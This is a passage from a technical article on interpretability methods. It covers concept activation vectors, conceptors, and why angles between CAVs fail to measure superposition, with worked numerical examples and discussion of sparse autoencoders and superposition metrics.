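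Rane and colleagues, who developed ICON, tested it by simulating images and 100 concepts, only 15 of which affected the images. They trained 90 networks and compared how each method divided importance among the concepts with the correct division, which was each concept's share of the layer's variance. Errors could range from 0 (exact) to 1 (complete disagreement). In the two layers before the output, ICON's errors were 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven alternatives, which included CAVs. At the output, a standard regression measure was slightly better than ICON (0.14 against 0.15). ICON estimates shares of variance, while probes and CAVs measure other things, so part of their error reflects the choice of measure.

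The skin cancer tests are more relevant to entanglement. A VGG16 network was trained on pictures without an artificial microscope lens around the edge. The researchers then added the lens to more and more of the melanoma pictures in the test data, which raised its correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON gave the lens less than 1% of the total importance in the last two layers every time, while a linear probe gave it up to 12%. In networks trained with the lens as a shortcut, ICON's figure at the output rose to 43% as the shortcut became more common. These percentages leave out the variance that no supplied concept explains, which was about 80% or more in the hidden layers examined.

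ICON also helped explain a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, where chance was 50%. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex, while a probe also pointed to body mass index and other health measures. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%. Most of the network's accuracy above chance had therefore depended on sex, consistent with ICON's attribution.

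ICON produces a list of shares rather than a cleaner CAV for each concept. The directions it finds represent mixtures of concepts, and the ICON paper leaves steering with them to future work. The shares describe how the activations vary, so an analyst still needs an intervention to show that the output depends on a concept.

### Conceptors: several directions for one concept

A concept may take up more than one direction, as sentiment does if a model represents word choice and tone separately. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, represent each concept with a matrix called a conceptor. They collect activations for 100 pairs of contrasting sentences, with both sides pooled, and find the main directions in which these activations extend. The conceptor multiplies the activation's extent along each direction by

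σ / (σ + c),

where σ is the average squared projection of the training activations onto that direction, and c is a constant that the analyst chooses. If c is 0.01, a direction with σ = 1 keeps 99% of its value and one with σ = 0.0001 keeps 1%.

Conceptors can be combined using logic. "NOT B" is the identity matrix minus B's conceptor, so it keeps what B would suppress, and "A AND B" keeps the directions that both retain. Combining the two operations makes it possible to steer towards one concept while suppressing a related one. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues first measured the overlap between the ten main directions of each concept, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. The overlap was about 0.19 between sentiment and political leaning, and about 0.50 between views on abortion and views on LGBTQ rights. Some of this overlap may be common to all text, because they don't subtract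 the average activation first. Each concept's strongest direction may simply be that average, and sharing it would add 0.1 to the overlap.

They tested the combinations on Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small language model, with 300 multiple-choice questions for each pair of concepts. In each question, one option expressed both concepts, two expressed one each, and one was neutral. The table gives the average probability of choosing two of these options.

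| Steering | Abortion only | LGBTQ rights only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Abortion AND NOT LGBTQ rights | 0.27 | 0.22 |

The combination separated the two concepts in the intended direction. But the ordinary abortion conceptor already raised the first probability to 0.25, and suppressing LGBTQ rights added only 0.02. These results also come from the best settings for each method, which makes small differences less convincing.

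Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues compared conceptors with two kinds of added vector for steering single concepts on 500 new prompts. With the 2-billion-parameter model, conceptors raised the target concept's score more often than the vectors did (68% against 56% for sentiment, 53% against 50% for political leaning, and 54% against 50% for depression). One form of conceptor steering produced overlong, usually repetitive text in 13% of settings and a stronger form did so in 38%, compared with 30% and 58% for the two vectors.

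These results don't show that conceptors outperform a relative CAV, because neither vector was the usual difference between the two sides of a concept, such as positive minus negative. A conceptor built from both sides also can't be used to choose which side to steer toward. On political questions, it raised the probability of left-leaning answers from 0.64 to 0.80, strengthening the model's existing tendency.

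These conceptors probably do not isolate a concept. With one common setting, those for the two Gemma models kept the equivalent of about 196 to 198 directions, averaged over layers. The maximum was 200, one for each training sentence. The conceptors therefore kept nearly everything the sentences shared or differed in, including their topics and style.

### When the overlap is part of the meaning

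Some concepts may overlap because they are related. Braun gives the example of sentiment and toxicity, since toxic text is usually negative. Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart argued in the 1980s that such overlap is useful because it lets what a network learns about one thing carry over to similar things. Making the representations of related concepts perpendicular would lose that benefit.

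Kozlowski and colleagues compared word vectors with people's ratings of 301 words on 28 scales. In a 12-billion-parameter model, the cosines between the scales' directions had a correlation of 0.76 with the correlations between the scales in people's ratings. Scales that people use in similar ways therefore tend to have similar directions, which random packing would not explain.

Kozlowski and colleagues also tried whitening, which removes the correlations between dimensions across the model's vocabulary. It lowered the average correlation between projections and human ratings by about 20%, and they conclude that forced separation can distort the concepts. This is fairly good evidence against forced separation for descriptive uses, such as estimating how strongly the model associates a word with kindness. It is less direct evidence against Erogullari and colleagues' method, because whitening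 transforms the whole space, whereas their penalty moves only the chosen CAVs. Human ratings are also a questionable standard for an analyst who wants to separate associations that people usually make.

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that different concepts must have perpendicular directions in certain models. In the part of its proof about concepts with two values, such as striped or plain, switching a concept moves the activation by a fixed step along that concept's classifier weights and leaves the other concepts' classifier scores unchanged. If stripes have weights w₁ and grass has weights w₂, adding grass moves the activation along w₂. The stripes score stays the same only if w₁ · w₂ = 0, so the two directions must be perpendicular. This result applies to models that meet the proof's conditions and handle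 new combinations of concepts correctly. Networks with overlapping features don't meet those conditions, because the direction that detects a feature differs from the direction that adds it.

For editing, an isolated direction can be useful even if the overlap between concepts is meaningful. Someone adding a necktie to a photograph doesn't want to add a moustache too, however often the two appear together. Kozlowski and colleagues acknowledge that whitening reduces such side effects in language models. Removing a concept's direction changes a CAV more when the two are more similar. The warmth and empathy CAVs of Scherbakov and colleagues have a cosine of 0.943, so removing the empathy direction from the warmth CAV would leave a vector with a cosine of only √(1 − 0.943²) = 0.33 to the original. That vector might represent warmth without empathy, such as cheerful small talk, but "warmth" would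 no longer be an accurate name for it. Removing a direction that has a cosine of 0.163 with a CAV would leave a vector with a cosine of 0.99 to the original.

Right angles between adjusted CAVs therefore don't show that the network represents the concepts separately. Erogullari and colleagues changed only the CAVs, not the network or its activations. A layer with more dimensions than there are concepts always has room for perpendicular vectors, so the penalty can produce them whether or not the network's own features are perpendicular. To show that a network represents neckties separately from moustaches, an analyst would have to add neckties to photographs of clean-shaven men and check that the network's response to moustaches stays the same.

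## Why angles between CAVs do not measure superposition

The cosines between CAVs for different concepts do not show whether a layer uses superposition, even if the CAVs are built from unlimited examples. Superposition forces some feature directions to overlap, but two similar CAVs do not show that the layer has run out of room to keep its features orthogonal, nor do cosines near zero show that it hasn't.

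### Similar CAVs with room to spare

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents only two features, A and B. It has as many dimensions as features, so it has no superposition, whatever the angle between the two features' directions. Each feature is present in half of the inputs, where it adds a vector of length one to the activation. Each neuron also has independent noise with variance s². For each feature, the analyst builds a mean-difference CAV and a classifier-weight CAV. The second comes from a linear discriminant, which adjusts the mean difference for how activations vary within each set.

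Start with perpendicular features that often occur together. A lies along (1, 0) and B along (0, 1), and B appears in 80% of the inputs with A and 20% of those without. As in the earlier example of stripes and grass, the mean-difference CAV for A is (1, 0.6). By symmetry, the one for B is (0.6, 1). Their cosine is

(0.6 + 0.6) / (1 + 0.36) = 0.88.

For the discriminant, consider only the inputs with A. The first neuron varies by the noise alone, s². The second also varies because B is sometimes present and sometimes absent, which adds 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The variances are the same among the inputs without A, and within each set the two neurons vary independently. The discriminant therefore divides each entry of the mean difference by that neuron's variance, which gives

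(1/s², 0.6/(0.16 + s²)), or, rescaled, (1, 0.6s²/(0.16 + s²)).

At s² = 0.01, the second entry is 0.035, and the classifier CAVs for A and B have a cosine of 0.07. At s² = 1, the second entry is 0.52 and the cosine is 0.82. With little noise, the first neuron indicates A almost perfectly, so the classifier for A gives B very little weight. As noise makes that neuron less reliable, B becomes more useful for predicting A, and the classifier gives it more weight.

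Now suppose the features occur independently but their directions overlap. A lies along a = (1, 0) and B along b = (0.5, 0.87), 60 degrees apart, so their cosine is 0.5. B is equally common with and without A, so it cancels out of the mean difference for A. The mean differences are therefore exactly a and b, and their cosine is the true 0.5.

The classifier CAVs don't. Pahde and colleagues count the signals of other concepts among the distractors that tilt a classifier's weights, and B is such a distractor for A. Its coming and going has a variance of 0.25 along b, and the discriminant subtracts part of b to compensate:

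w_A = a − cb and w_B = b − ca, where c = 0.125/(0.25 + s²).

The cosine between the two classifier CAVs, w_A and w_B, is (0.5 − 2c + 0.5c²)/(1 − c + c²). As the noise vanishes, c approaches 0.5. In that limit, w_A is perpendicular to b, because (a − 0.5b) · b = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and w_B is likewise perpendicular to a. The two CAVs are then 120 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.5.

| | Perpendicular features that co-occur: mean difference | Perpendicular features that co-occur: classifier | Overlapping features that are independent: mean difference | Overlapping features that are independent: classifier |
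|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cosine | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Noise variance 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.46 |
| Noise variance 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| Noise variance 1 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

None of these cosines is related to superposition, and they don't reliably show the angle between the features either. For example, at a noise variance of about 0.22, the classifier CAVs for the overlapping features are exactly perpendicular.

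Using both methods on the same examples doesn't always show whether the features themselves point in similar directions. At a noise variance of 1, the perpendicular features give cosines of 0.88 and 0.82. Independent features with a true cosine of 0.88 would give 0.88 and 0.77. An analyst with real data could hardly tell the two cases apart, even though the features are perpendicular in the first and nearly parallel in the second.

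### Perpendicular CAVs in a crowded layer

A cosine of 0 between two CAVs also does not rule out superposition. In the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, one solution stored four features in two dimensions as two opposite pairs. Suppose those features are stripes (1, 0), snow (−1, 0), grass (0, 1) and fur (0, −1). The layer has twice as many features as dimensions, but an analyst who has labels only for stripes and grass will measure a cosine of 0. Four of the six possible pairs, including this one, give that result. Labelled concepts are a small sample of what a network represents, and they may not include the pairs that reveal superposition.

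In a larger layer, even a complete list of pairs would show very little. Two random directions in d dimensions have an average cosine of 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.044 for d = 512. About 95% of random pairs are therefore within 0.09 of zero. To see how much overlap superposition requires, take m directions of length one and put all their cosines in an m × m table:

- The diagonal entries are all 1, so the eigenvalues of the table add up to m.
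- The directions lie in d dimensions, so at most d of the eigenvalues are not zero.
- The squares of d numbers that add up to m have the smallest total when the numbers are equal, and that total is m²/d.
- The squares of the eigenvalues add up to the same total as the squares of all the entries in the table. Subtracting the m ones on the diagonal and dividing by the m(m − 1) other entries gives the smallest possible average squared cosine.

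The result is

average squared cosine ≥ (m − d) / (d(m − 1)).

The largest overlap can't be smaller than the square root of this number, a limit called the Welch bound. For three directions in a plane, it is √(1/4) = 0.5, which matches the arrangement of stripes, grass and fur at 120 degrees. For 2,000 directions in 512 dimensions, it is only 0.038. So a layer could in principle hold almost four times as many features as dimensions with overlaps of about 0.04, slightly less than the typical overlap between random directions. (The bound is a minimum, and for some values of m and d no arrangement reaches it.)

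Adding more features hardly changes the typical overlap. The smallest possible root-mean-square cosine in 512 dimensions is 0.031 for 1,024 directions and 0.044 for 100,000. A table of cosines can therefore look almost the same whether superposition is heavy, mild or absent.

An imperfect probe set easily produces overlaps of this size. Suppose the stripes and grass directions are perpendicular, and grass appears in 52% of the striped pictures and 48% of the others. The mean-difference CAV for stripes is then (1, 0.04), which has a cosine of 0.04 with the grass direction. Most collections of photographs are less balanced than this, so they would produce larger overlaps.

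A single larger cosine isn't convincing evidence either. A set of 2,000 random directions has about two million pairs, and the largest cosine among them is typically about 0.22.

### A test with known superposition

Nobody has the full list of features in a real network, but Bhattarai and Alhanai had it for the artificial activations in their steering study. Each activation was a weighted sum of 20 to 120 active features plus one target feature, which differed between the positive and negative sets. They varied the layer size from 512 to 5,120 dimensions, the number of features from 1 to 100 per dimension, and the intended maximum overlap from 0.04 to 0.24. Over 6,000 runs, each with 400 positive–negative pairs, they tested what could be learned from several measures of separation between the two sets.

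The signal-to-noise ratio closely tracked how accurately the mean difference recovered the target direction, but its correlation with the largest overlap between features was only −0.01. The only measure detectably correlated with that overlap was an estimate of how many dimensions the individual differences fill, and the correlation was weak (−0.12). The median correlation between signal-to-noise ratio and accuracy was 0.92 within a single configuration, so mixing different kinds of layer does not explain that link.

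The lack of a link to overlap makes sense because the other features were, by design, equally common in both sets, so they cancel on average, as B did in the overlapping case. Apart from sampling noise, the mean difference then points along the target feature, however much the other directions overlap with it. An analyst can therefore tell from good separation that the CAV is accurate, but not whether the layer is crowded.

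The test is indirect because it never compares the CAVs of two concepts. Bhattarai and Alhanai also don't report how their measures changed with the number of features per dimension, which defines superposition. Some of the settings are also impossible. For example, with 5,120 features in 512 dimensions, the Welch bound is 0.042, so no arrangement could meet the target of 0.04. If the analysis used the target overlaps rather than the achieved ones, the correlation of −0.01 is less informative.

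### What large cosines reflect

Packing many features into a large layer requires only small overlaps, so the large cosines between real CAVs need another explanation. Scherbakov and colleagues have 1,036 CAVs in each model. The layers of Qwen3-8B have 4,096 dimensions, so all its CAVs could be perpendicular. Yet six directions account for 64% of their combined squared length, although it takes 46 to reach 90%.

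Scherbakov and colleagues summarise this as 10.3 effective directions. The calculation is closely related to the one behind the Welch bound. The average squared cosine in the table, including each CAV's cosine of 1 with itself, is 1/10.3, so a typical cosine is about 0.31 in size. That is about 20 times the typical 0.016 for random directions in 4,096 dimensions, so a shortage of dimensions is a poor explanation for the overlap.

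Much of the overlap seems to come from a shared contrast between good and bad. The strongest of the six directions, which accounts for 24% of the total, separates pairs such as earning trust and breaking trust. To check this with outside data, Scherbakov and colleagues subtracted the average activation for one-star product reviews from the average for five-star ones. In the middle layers, this difference had a cosine of about 0.3 with the average of all the concept CAVs.

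Kozlowski and colleagues found a similar pattern in word vectors with only 28 scales, such as kind–cruel. Many of the cosines between the scales' directions were below 0.05, but many others were between 0.1 and 0.3. When they projected words onto the 28 directions, three components captured 40–55% of the variation, compared with about 11% if the scales had been unrelated. These spaces have over a thousand dimensions, so all 28 directions could have been orthogonal.

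The overlaps are also similar in different models. For each concept, Scherbakov and colleagues compared its cosines with the other 1,035 concepts across Qwen, Llama and Gemma, and found a median rank correlation of 0.987. Accidental overlaps from packing should differ between separately trained models, so this is good evidence that most of the overlap has another source. But that source could be the stories rather than the models, because all three models were given the same ones. If the characters in the warmth stories are usually empathetic too, the CAVs for warmth and empathy will be similar in every model.

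### Two directions or one

Warmth and empathy have a cosine of 0.943 in Qwen, so their CAVs may be two noisy estimates of the same direction. Scherbakov and colleagues tested this by splitting each concept's stories into two halves, with 500 stories on each side of the contrast, and building a CAV from each half. They used the cosine between a concept's two CAVs to measure the noise, and adjusted it to estimate the noise with the full set of stories. They then measured the cosine between each concept and its nearest neighbour, taking one CAV from each half so that shared sampling noise couldn't inflate the result.

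The cosines were converted to sines, which are easier to compare at small angles. In all three models, every concept was more than 2.4 times as far from its nearest neighbour as noise alone would explain. For warmth and empathy, the sine is 0.33, compared with about 0.10 between the two halves of a typical concept.

This rules out sampling noise as the explanation, but it doesn't show that the network represents two features. CAVs for the same concept can differ by more than this when different language models write the stories. Their median cosine is 0.87, which corresponds to a sine of 0.49, so this test would count a typical concept's CAVs as distinct concepts.

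A CAV also depends on the format of the stories. Scherbakov and colleagues gave Qwen the same stories in five formats, such as plain text or a chatbot's reply, and the average cosine between CAVs for the same concept ranged from 0.92 to 0.97. The CAVs for warmth and empathy are about as similar as CAVs for one concept in two formats. Warmth and empathy can still be distinct, because changing the format moves many CAVs in similar ways, which can leave the angles between them largely intact. But comparing a warmth CAV from one format with an empathy CAV from another would be a mistake.

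### Angles depend on the coordinates

The cosine between two CAVs depends on each neuron's scale, which is often arbitrary. Suppose a layer ends in ReLU and two mean-difference CAVs in it are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. If we multiply the first neuron's incoming weights and constant by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, its value becomes ten times larger, but the next layer receives the same input, so the network gives the same output for every picture. The CAVs are now (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine of 99/101 ≈ 0.98. The CAVs for the same two concepts can therefore be perpendicular in one network and almost parallel in another that behaves identically.

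*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) describes the same problem at the output of a language model. The model turns the text so far into one vector and has another vector for each word it could produce next. The probability of a word depends on the dot product of the two. Suppose the text's vector is (2, 3) and the directions for two concepts among the word vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The dot products are 2 and 3. They are still 2 and 3 if the text's vector becomes (2, 1) and the concept directions become (1, 0) and (1, 1). Transforming all the text and word vectors in this way leaves the model's predictions unchanged, but the cosine between the concepts goes from 0 to 0.71. Training depends only on the predictions, so it doesn't determine which angle is right.

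The cosine between two vectors depends on the inner product, a rule for multiplying them, and the ordinary dot product is only one option. Park and colleagues use what they call a causal inner product, which makes two concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently. For example, a word can be English or French and also male or female, as in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine", so these two concepts must be perpendicular. English-to-French and English-to-Russian can't vary independently, because a word can't be changed from English into both, so they don't have to be perpendicular.

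Checking every pair of concepts would be impractical, so they assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing one freely varying concept reveals almost nothing about another. This leads to a family of possible rules with one free number per dimension. Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing these numbers, so they use the simplest option:

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v,

where Σ is the covariance of the word vectors across the vocabulary. It amounts to whitening the word vectors, as Kozlowski and colleagues did, and then using the ordinary dot product.

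This inner product is useful because it links the direction among the word vectors that measures a concept to the direction that changes the concept when added to the text's vector. But finding perpendicular concepts under it doesn't show that a model has no superposition, because it was designed to make separate concepts perpendicular. The formula uses no concept labels, so checking whether named concepts are perpendicular under it does test the assumption, though the test may be easy to pass. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critical reply, reports that the same perpendicularity appears almost everywhere, including where it shouldn't. One reason is that whitening removes the large shared directions that make vectors similar, and in the thousands of dimensions that remain, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular.

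How much activations can be changed without affecting what the model computes depends on where in the network the analyst takes them. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives the example of attention, in which a transformer compares vectors called queries and keys. In standard attention, a matching change to the keys can undo almost any linear change to the queries, so the angles between key vectors give no information about what the model computes. These changes don't affect the residual stream, the main series of activations that the layers read from and add to, so they are not a reason to avoid measuring angles there.

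Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a particular trained network are real, but they argue that anyone making a more general claim should show that the angles are similar across training runs.

Rescaling a neuron changes the two kinds of CAV in opposite ways. A mean difference is a movement of the activation, so it scales with the activations. Classifier weights are used to score activations, so they have to scale the opposite way to keep the scores the same. The dot product of the weights with the mean difference therefore stays the same. It is the change in the classifier's score when the activation moves by the mean difference, and unlike the cosine between two CAVs of the same kind, it doesn't depend on the coordinates.

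Superposition doesn't depend on the coordinates either. Stretching a plane can make two features 60 degrees apart perpendicular, but it can't make three features in the plane perpendicular to one another. Two features can also each have a linear detector that ignores the other feature completely, as the classifier CAVs for the overlapping features did when the noise vanished. No set of linear detectors can do this for three features in a plane. Superposition depends on the number of features relative to the number of dimensions, which can't be determined from the angle between two features.

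### How to test whether two named concepts overlap

Analysts often have a narrower question, such as whether the directions for warmth and empathy overlap in one layer of one model. They can answer this with CAVs if they control the examples and the noise.

1. **Balance the examples.** Collect equal numbers of examples with both concepts, with only the first, with only the second, and with neither. For warmth and empathy, the third group might include a gruff doctor who understands exactly what a patient fears, and the second a cheerful host who doesn't notice that a guest is upset. Better still, use pairs of examples that differ in only one of the two concepts. If a combination can't exist, the data can't fully separate the concepts. Keep the layer, the text format and the source of the examples the same throughout.

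2. **Calculate both kinds of CAV.** Use the cosine between the mean differences as the estimate of overlap. With balanced examples, it would be 0 for the perpendicular features in the table and 0.5 for the overlapping ones. Then calculate the cosine between the classifier CAVs as a check. It should also be near 0 for perpendicular features, while for overlapping features it should be lower than the mean-difference cosine and may be negative. If the pattern is different, look for something else that varies with both concepts. A comparison with the original, unbalanced examples shows how much of the overlap came from the choice of examples.

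3. **Split the examples in half.** Build each CAV twice, from separate halves, and keep paired or closely related examples in the same half. Measure the cosine between the two concepts using CAVs from different halves. Noise pulls this cosine towards zero, which can be corrected by dividing by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the cosines between each concept's own two halves. For example, if the concepts have a cosine of 0.34 across halves, and their own halves agree at 0.9 and 0.8, the corrected value is 0.34/√0.72 = 0.40. If r₁ or r₂ is low, collect more examples instead of relying on the correction.

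4. **Compare with a realistic baseline.** The standard deviation of 1/√d for random directions is often too small, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If a 512-dimensional layer varies about as much as 20 equally strong directions would, CAVs built from shuffled labels will have cosines with a standard deviation of about 1/√20 = 0.22, five times the value for random directions. It is also worth comparing the result with other real concepts. In the study by Scherbakov and colleagues, random groups of concepts had an average cosine of about 0.07. A cosine of 0.16 would be ten standard deviations from zero for random directions in Qwen, but it is about the median for warmth.

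5. **Look for a simpler explanation.** In text, two CAVs may overlap because their examples share vocabulary. Scherbakov and colleagues tested the effect of vocabulary on single CAVs by replacing the 30 most distinctive words on each side with neutral nouns such as "thing" and "place", and then rebuilding the CAVs. For eight of the ten concepts they tried, the new CAV had a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with the old one, but for "utilitarian push" it was only 0.78. Doing this for both concepts would show how much of their overlap depends on particular words.

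6. **Check the coordinates.** Repeat the comparison after dividing each neuron's values by their standard deviation. If the cosine changes a lot, report both values and how each was calculated. If the practical concern is side effects, test them directly by steering with one CAV and measuring how the other concept changes in the output.

This procedure might give a corrected cosine of 0.6 between warmth and empathy in layer 22 of Qwen3-8B with balanced stories, well above the values for shuffled labels. That would be good evidence that the two directions overlap in that layer, in those coordinates. But the layer could still have far more dimensions than features, or far fewer.

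## Measuring superposition with a fuller set of features

CAVs cover only the concepts someone thought to name, so comparing them can't show how many features share a layer. To count features, an analyst needs a complete list of them, with each one's direction and how often it is present. Researchers have such a list only for artificial networks whose features they chose themselves.

### Toy models with known features

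Elhage and colleagues generated inputs as lists of n feature values. Each value is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the list x by a matrix W to get m neuron values, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to recover the list:

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Training minimises the squared difference between x′ and x, with more weight on important features. Column i of W is the direction of feature i. Its length ends up near 1 if the network stores the feature and near 0 if not, so the squared lengths add up to roughly the number of stored features. For a network with 400 features and 30 neurons, "Toy Models of Superposition" divides 30 by that total to get the dimensions per stored feature. As the features became rarer, this figure fell from 1, with a long plateau at 1/2, where the network stored features in pairs that pointed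 in opposite directions.

Because an average hides differences between features, they also defined a dimensionality for each one:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)².

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length one, and the sum runs over all the features, including i itself. The numerator measures how fully the network stores the feature, and the denominator measures how many features share its direction. For three features of length one at 120 degrees in a plane, each cosine is −0.5, so each feature has

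D = 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3.

Each feature in an opposite pair has a dimensionality of 1/2. Each feature in a pentagon has a dimensionality of 2/5, so the five features together fill the plane's 2 dimensions.

A dimensionality below 1 shows that a feature overlaps others, but not that the layer has too few dimensions to keep them all at right angles. Two features 60 degrees apart in a plane each have a dimensionality of 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, although the plane has room for both at right angles. An analyst who knew about only two of the three features at 120 degrees would also calculate 0.8 for each, and would need the full list of features to distinguish the two cases.

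### Why rare features are worth packing

Interference makes the stored values less accurate, so packing is useful only if interference is uncommon. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features share one neuron. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. The network adds 1 to the neuron for the first feature and subtracts 1 for the second. A ReLU then recovers the first feature from positive values and the second from negative values. This fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and the network recovers neither. The expected squared error is therefore 2p².

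The alternative is to store one feature exactly and always guess the average for the other, which has an expected error of p(1 − p). Packing has a lower expected error whenever p is below one third. If each feature is present 5% of the time, the error is 0.005 with packing and 0.0475 with the alternative, but if each is present half the time, the errors are 0.5 and 0.25.

The ReLU matters because the best linear readout explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. Adding the ReLU raises this to 95% at p = 0.05. The neuron's raw value still ranks inputs well at that p, with an AUROC of about 0.98 for the first feature and, once the sign is reversed, for the second. Two CAVs can therefore both easily pass a held-out test even though their features share a single dimension.

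The arrangement also depends on which features occur together. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, features that always occurred together tended to get perpendicular directions, or neighbouring ones if there weren't enough dimensions. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions. A toy network with enough dimensions would therefore give stripes and grass separate directions, however often they appeared together.

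### Estimating the list with a sparse autoencoder

For real networks, researchers try to estimate the list with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that learns from the activations without concept labels. In a common version, it turns an activation a into a longer list z and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

z = ReLU(Ea + c),  a′ = z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ + … .

Training minimises ‖a − a′‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …). The second term makes most entries of z zero for any one input, and the analyst sets its strength with λ. Each entry zᵢ is called a latent and is a candidate feature with direction uᵢ. Its frequency is the share of inputs for which zᵢ is above zero. Together, the directions form the autoencoder's dictionary. After training, people or language models name the latents by looking at the inputs that activate them.

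Each latent has two vectors, a row of E that detects it and a direction uᵢ that adds it to the activation. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) note in *Steering LLMs?* that Haufe and colleagues drew the same distinction for brain recordings. The directions uᵢ are therefore the ones to compare when measuring overlap, just as mean differences are for CAVs.

Some evidence suggests that this works when the true features are known. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) compares artificial systems that contain the same features but mix them into their neurons differently. Comparing their neurons can therefore make the systems look less alike than they are. Autoencoders recovered the shared features without being given them in advance.

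### From a list to a number

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, turn the latents into a count of "effective features". They calculate each latent's share pᵢ of the total activation and then

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Four latents with equal shares give F = 4. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition, so four equal latents in two neurons score 2.

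Bereska and colleagues tested it on 100 toy networks with 20 features squeezed into 5 neurons each. The autoencoder scores correlated at 0.94 with scores calculated from the networks' own weights. This is good evidence that the autoencoder step preserves differences between networks. It doesn't show that the formula counts the right thing, because both sets of scores use the same formula. If three features in two neurons have shares of 80%, 10% and 10%, F is 1.9 and the score is 0.95. They would not call this superposition, although there are more features than neurons. The formula also ignores the directions of the latents.

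The measure did give sensible results for small networks that sort or reverse sequences. When Bereska and colleagues forced these networks into fewer and fewer dimensions, F never rose clearly above the number of dimensions, and the networks eventually failed at the task. This is probably because such tasks use most of their features on every input, so packing in more features than dimensions doesn't help.

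For one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, they found 21,000 active latents but only 5,600 effective features. Elsewhere, the paper gives about 10,000 for the same layer, or 20 per neuron. They recommend comparing networks measured with the same settings instead of relying on absolute counts.

Effective rank applies the same formula to the strengths of the main directions in a set of vectors to estimate how many dimensions the set uses. *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) uses it to calculate the number of features per effective dimension, and adds a measure of overlap scaled by the Welch bound. Such a ratio can mislead when it is based on a partial list of related concepts. For the CAVs of Scherbakov and colleagues, a similar calculation gives about 100 concepts per effective direction, even though the layer has more dimensions than there are CAVs.

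Shi and colleagues propose counting only the features that a given type of decoder can recover to a chosen accuracy, then dividing by the number of dimensions. If the decoder must explain more than half the variance, two rare features in one neuron give a score of 2 with a ReLU decoder and 0 with a linear one. Because the score depends on the decoder, a report should name the decoder. This is the clearest definition of the three, but applying it requires knowing the true feature values.

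### Did a larger dictionary resolve superposition?

In *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that autoencoders removed superposition from a medical image network. They trained the network on over 100,000 microscope images of neurons grown from the stem cells of healthy people and people with Parkinson's disease. It learned to tell healthy neurons from those with three kinds of mutation, with about 90% accuracy. They then trained autoencoders of several sizes on a layer with 512 channels. The overlap in the table is the average cosine between the latents' directions.

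| Latents | Penalty λ | Latents in use | Variance not explained | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 50 | 587 | 34% | 0.160 |
| 1,024 | 800 | 1,021 | 73% | 0.104 |
| 2,048 | 800 | 2,035 | 53% | 0.089 |
| 4,096 | 800 | 3,970 | 40% | 0.082 |
| 8,192 | 800 | 3,733 | 30% | 0.104 |
| 4,096 | 200 | 3,850 | 24% | 0.099 |
| 4,096 | 3,200 | 3,866 | 72% | 0.052 |

The dictionary of 4,096 latents with a penalty of 800 has about half the overlap of the first row, which stands in for the original network. But the image network is the same in every row, so the differences can only come from the autoencoders. With 4,096 latents, changing the penalty alone lowered the overlap from 0.099 to 0.052, and the lowest value came from an autoencoder that left 72% of the variance unexplained. The first row also has a much weaker penalty than the others, so comparing it with them mixes two changes. Doubling the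 dictionary to 8,192 latents raised the overlap again.

If the dictionary of 4,096 latents is right, the layer holds 3,970 features in 512 dimensions, or nearly eight per dimension. That would be evidence of heavy superposition. The autoencoder can make the features easier to study by giving each one its own latent, but it doesn't reduce the superposition in the layer itself.

Effective rank also increased with dictionary size. Some increase is expected, because the rank of a 512-channel layer can't exceed 512, while a list of several thousand latents has no such limit. An autoencoder of the same size with random directions would show how much of the increase comes from the extra entries alone.

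The study's best evidence is that the latents predicted how many cells in an image were dying better than the original channels did. The network had never been given labels for this count. For one mutation, the explained variance rose from 0.288 to 0.345. That result came from the dictionary of 8,192 latents, which had more overlap than the one of 4,096, so lower overlap doesn't seem to explain the improvement. The study supports using autoencoders on these images, but it doesn't show that superposition was resolved.

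### How the list can be wrong

An autoencoder can split one feature into several latents. Suppose four features have equal shares of the activation, and a larger dictionary replaces one of them, "grass", with "lawn" and "meadow", each with half of its share. The effective count rises from 4 to 4.8, although the network hasn't changed. In a network with 64 neurons, Bereska and colleagues saw the count keep rising as they enlarged the dictionary when the penalty was weak, but level off when it was stronger. With a very strong penalty, the autoencoder suppressed the features altogether.

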